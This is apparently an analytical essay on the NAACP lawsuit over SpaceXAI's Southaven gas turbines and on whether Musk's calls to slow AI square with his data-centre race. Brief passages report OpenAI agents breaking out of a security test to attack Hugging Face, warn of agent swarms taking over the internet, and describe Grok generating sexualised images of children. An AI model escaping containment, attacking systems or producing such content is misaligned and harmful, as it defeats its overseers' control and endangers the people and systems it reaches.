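Race is also part of the dispute. Colossus 1 stands beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis. About 94 per cent of Tennessee residents within five miles of the Southaven plant are Black, according to Stanciuc. Southaven itself is about 39 per cent Black.

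xAI presents the project as a way to revive Memphis's industry and make the city the centre of a "Digital Delta" of advanced manufacturing. Local supporters point to jobs and property tax revenue, and xAI has planned a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling. Reeves warned that shutting down the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption" to Mississippi's economy.

These benefits come from the data centres, which a company can build with permits. xAI gained time by skipping the permits. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a year's delay to the first 239 MW of Colossus 2 would have cost xAI $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion in revenue.

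### NAACP v. xAI

The NAACP sued SpaceXAI, still named as xAI in the court papers, and its subsidiary MZX Tech, which owns the Southaven plant, on 14 April 2026. The case is a citizen suit, which allows private parties to enforce the Clean Air Act. The NAACP alleges that the companies built a source of pollution without either the permit Mississippi requires or the stricter permit for a major source, and that they broke the federal rules on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and proper controls, and to impose penalties.

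SpaceXAI answered that it had relied on the regulator's letter, that the turbines were mobile sources and that the NAACP had no right to sue. The reliance argument has some force, because the company asked the responsible agency and received a written answer. The claim that the turbines are mobile is harder to defend. Federal emission standards treat a turbine as stationary if it does not move while it works, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The turbines in Southaven stand on concrete pads, and one of the smaller models is almost 100 feet (30 metres) long once installed and weighs more than 200,000 pounds (90 tonnes).

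The federal government then sided with the company. On 15 June, the Justice Department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asking to join the case as a plaintiff and have it dismissed. The United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue for dismissal, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin joined the request in July.

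The department attached a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and described Grok as one of only three AI models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He wrote that it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in one operation. He warned that a shortage of energy or computing capacity would severely affect many military tools.

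All of that could be true without the military needing every turbine. SpaceX also rents out computers at Colossus 2, and Musk expected only about a tenth of the company's compute to go to training Grok. The department told the court that its reasons did not determine whether the case should end.

The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit, and the department argued that this must include the power to dismiss one. Penalties go to the US Treasury, so the department also argued that a private group seeking them against the government's wishes is exercising a power that the Constitution gives to the president.

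Judge Debra M. Brown rejected this on 19 October, ruling that the government could join the case but not end it (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Congress had meant citizens to be able to sue when regulators declined to act. Congress had also let the government block such a suit by bringing its own enforcement case and pursuing it diligently, but the EPA had not brought one. Brown called the national-security argument irrelevant to the motion.

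Four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the case could not continue over the government's objection, the argument she had just rejected. The new claim may be most useful for an appeal.

On 30 October Brown also refused SpaceXAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Act, that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and that citizen suits were constitutional. She reasoned that the plaintiffs were not using the president's power because they were seeking penalties to redress harm to themselves. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown found the state had fairly stated its position to the company, but that this did not bind the court.

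The ruling removed SpaceXAI's main legal defence but did not find that the company had broken the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes. The NAACP still has to prove which turbines the companies installed and ran without permits, and how much those turbines could emit. The court would then have to choose a remedy. In May, the NAACP asked for an order to stop the turbines while the case continues. Brown had not ruled on the request by late October, and Earthjustice lists no ruling after 30 October.

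An appeals court could still decide the constitutional question differently. In an earlier Clean Air Act case, eight judges of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, worried that citizen suits could usurp the government's role in deciding whom to prosecute. Seven disagreed, partly because the government had supported that suit, whereas it opposes the plaintiffs in this one.

### What a penalty could cost

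The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court found one violation for each of the 69 turbines counted in July, the maximum would be about $8.6 million a day. Anthropic's fee of $1.25 billion a month comes to about $41 million a day, nearly five times as much, but it covers computers at both Colossus sites, and the Southaven turbines do not power Colossus 1.

The actual penalty could be much lower. Courts consider whether a company acted in good faith, and the regulator's letter should help SpaceXAI show that it did. They also consider how much a company gained by breaking the rules, which could count heavily against SpaceXAI. An order to switch the turbines off could cost SpaceXAI more than the maximum penalty, unless the grid connection it announced with TVA in November can replace most of the turbines' power.

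## Musk's calls to slow AI and his reasons for building

Before rushing to build Colossus in Memphis, Musk had called for a pause in AI development. In March 2023, he and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. They urged AI laboratories to "immediately pause" work on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, according to Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023). The institute's biggest contributor was the Musk Foundation, Carrier Management (2023) reported.

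Musk incorporated xAI in the same month. The press learned of the company only in April, so most of the other signatories probably didn't know that one of them was starting a competitor to OpenAI. Even before that news, Das (2023), in *Halting AI*, accused Musk of having an ulterior motive.

A pause would have barely constrained xAI, which had no model yet and could have worked towards GPT-4's level while OpenAI paused. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not define how to measure a model's "power". But Musk did not break the terms he had signed, since xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, after the six months would have ended, and rated the model below GPT-4.

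Musk doesn't seem to have expected a pause. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree," he said in June 2023 (Mollman, 2023). He had worried about AI long before xAI existed. In April 2023, he recalled using his only one-on-one meeting with then-President Barack Obama to push for AI regulation (Fortune, 2023).

### Why he joined in

At xAI's public launch in July 2023, Musk said he would pause the development of really advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build such an AI in a good way.

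He later gave a more personal reason. In June 2025 he said at an event for start-up founders that he had put off working on AI because he didn't want to make *The Terminator* real, but then realised that it would happen with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. A month later he said that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he would still want to be there to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*), which may be honest but is not a safety argument.

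Musk did not become noticeably less worried about AI as Colossus grew. In October 2024, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, 2024). In December 2025 he said he would like to slow down AI and robotics but that this was impossible (Starkville Daily News, *Elon Musk Warns He Wants to 'Slow Down AI and Robotics'*, 2025).

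### What he said in 2026

In July 2026 Musk proposed that the leading AI companies test each other's models for a week or two before release and hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. He wanted the government to act only if a company failed to address a problem others had flagged. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others already share information about threats. That month Musk also endorsed Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's proposal for a US-led standards body to evaluate frontier models before release, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

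In August he gave a bleaker reason for building AI to the staff of Cursor, the coding company SpaceX had bought. He said that AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. The Information reported the remark, which is paraphrased rather than quoted in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026).

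Landymore calls this reasoning senseless, because if nobody can control such an AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it. But developers might still influence what an AI values before they lose the ability to correct it. Musk had argued along these lines in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026, saying that people could not expect to control a far greater intelligence but could try to give it good values. On that view, it matters a great deal who builds the AI if some developers are better at this than others.

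On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

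He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and its training as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

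Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for research on making AI safe, but he was not asking companies to stop training models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when Musk asked for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Within hours of Dario Amodei's call to slow down, Musk replied, "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed and said OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that Anthropic had already committed to giving, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026).

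Two or three days later, Musk narrowed his endorsement while speaking by video to the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. He was in Memphis, living in a trailer while his company installed GPUs. In a partial transcript published in Chinese by 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he concedes that he had perhaps said more than he should have. He said he had meant that Amodei was right about the danger, and that he had tried to clarify this on X, but far fewer people noticed the clarification. 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) also reports that he did not accept Amodei's whole plan.

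He still warned that "the danger of AI is very significant at this point," in the English version quoted in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026). He again proposed that competitors test each other's models, which he said could start at once without a meeting of the United Nations. But a week or two of testing would delay a release by only that long, and would not limit how fast a company trains its next model or how many GPUs it buys. It is therefore a stretch to describe Musk's position in September 2026 as a call to slow AI, since he supported such a call for a few days at most before backing a safety check.

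Neither Musk nor SpaceXAI appears to have made any specific commitment since then, either to admit evaluators or to develop models more slowly. Here are his main statements next to what his company was doing at the time:

| Date | Musk's statement | His company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Signs the letter asking for a pause | Incorporated as xAI |
| July 2023 | Would pause advanced AI if he could | Launches publicly |
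| October 2024 | 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad" | Doubling Colossus 1 to 200,000 GPUs |
| December 2025 | Would like to slow AI, but it is impossible | Buys a third building for Colossus |
| September 2026 | "Dario is right" | Installing GPUs in Memphis; in October, plans 10 more gigawatts for 2027 |

### Can he want a slowdown and still race?

The best defence of Musk is that a company that stops alone only lets the others get ahead. When he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, he said, "There is no agreement to limit AI" (quoted in techyes, *Here we are in 2026 and ai is scary smart*, 2026). Experts cited by Fortune (2026) also say that no company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

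A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that two equal companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing also makes an accident more likely, so each company that races costs both of them 2 in expected damage, meaning the size of the damage multiplied by its probability. The results are:

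| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if they slowed down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. A's owner can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still race until there is one, so Musk did not contradict himself by signing the 2023 letter and then building Colossus.

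But this only works if the expected damage is fairly small. If each racer reduced both companies' payoffs by 4 instead of 2, A would do better to slow down whatever B did, getting 5 instead of 4 if B slowed down and −2 instead of −3 if B raced. Racing is the better choice only if the damage to each company is less than 3. These numbers include only the damage to the two companies, and an owner who cares about humanity has to add everyone else's losses. According to Legum, Musk more or less agreed in September that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. With a risk near that size, it's hard to see how the total damage could be below 3.

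Musk could reply that the danger his own company adds matters, not the total. If several other companies will build the same systems anyway, one more may add very little danger. That's reasonable, but the defence then depends on how SpaceXAI affects the race.

The example also suggests that someone who wants a joint slowdown could promise to slow down if the other side does, and let outsiders check that the promise is kept. If the other side refuses, whoever made the offer has lost nothing. Musk could make such an offer without giving up any GPUs, and he could make it believable by admitting evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. He hasn't done so, which is better evidence against him than the size of Colossus. Amodei's three steps, as he states them, don't include a ban on new data centres.

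### What SpaceXAI adds to the race

One objection to the defence is that building faster pressures everyone else to do the same. If B is sure A will race, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races as well. Musk's plan to add 10 gigawatts in a year, announced less than six weeks after he said "Dario is right", gives his competitors little reason to think he would hold back.

I would not put too much weight on the raw number of chips, however.

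If the supply of memory chips limits the industry, as Musk says, then most of the GPUs SpaceX didn't buy would go to other buyers. SpaceX would then mainly be putting GPUs to work sooner. Its models also probably put less pressure on the leading AI companies than those companies put on each other. In July 2026, Musk called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026).

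The lease to Anthropic is harder to reconcile with this defence. If Musk is building to keep other companies from getting there first, it makes little sense to rent the machines to the company in front. The arrangement has also grown. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filings show agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity. The original monthly fee would bring in roughly $44 billion over the full term.

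Musk might say that Anthropic would otherwise rent elsewhere, which is partly true, though capacity on that scale is scarce. The lease also gives him some power over how fast a leading developer can move. When a user on X suggested in July that he could "kill" Anthropic, he answered that he would never cut it off in a way that hurt it badly. That is decent behaviour towards a customer, but it rules out one of the few ways he could slow AI. By November he was mocking Anthropic's fears about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

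### Is SpaceXAI the safer developer?

Musk told Cursor's staff that AI will eventually escape human control. If he is right, the case for SpaceXAI building it first depends on the company being more careful than its rivals or better at giving an AI good values, and little in its public record supports either claim.

Grok's ordinary safeguards have failed. Legum, citing the New York Times, writes that a review by the Canadian Center for Child Protection found Grok had created dozens of sexualised images of children at users' request early in 2026. Landymore lists earlier episodes in which Grok voiced racist beliefs and called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler. These failures provide little direct evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. SpaceXAI's rivals have had failures closer to loss of control. OpenAI had one involving its agents at Hugging Face, and Amodei describes similar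 but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Still, a company that can't reliably prevent basic failures has not shown that it can instil good values in a much more powerful system.

Since 2023, Musk has argued that the safest AI is one that seeks the truth. He says an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to keep humanity around, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. But an AI could find people interesting without caring about their welfare, just as biologists find mice interesting and still run experiments that harm many of them. The plan also requires developers to reliably train a model to value truth. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that researchers had not yet solved how to align a superintelligence with human aims, according to 凤凰网.

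### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think Musk's warnings are mostly convenient. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argues that the three-word endorsement required no sacrifice from him, and that he and Altman went quiet when President Trump rejected pacing and called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". This is a little unfair to Musk, who repeated at the All-In Summit, around the time of Trump's attack, that AI was very dangerous. But he doesn't seem to have defended a slowdown against the president.

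His rivals face similar suspicions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The venture capitalist Roger McNamee, quoted by Legum, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI want the government to ban cheaper open-source competitors in the name of safety.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything Musk has said. He was warning about AI years before he had an AI company to protect. In September 2026 he backed away from Amodei's plan, even though slowing the leading companies would have given Grok time to catch up. Mutual testing would suit him better, because SpaceXAI could study its competitors' best models before release and, being further behind, would have more to learn from them than they would from Grok. When the host at the summit asked whether companies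 might use the tests to steal from each other, Musk said it would be visible in the logs.
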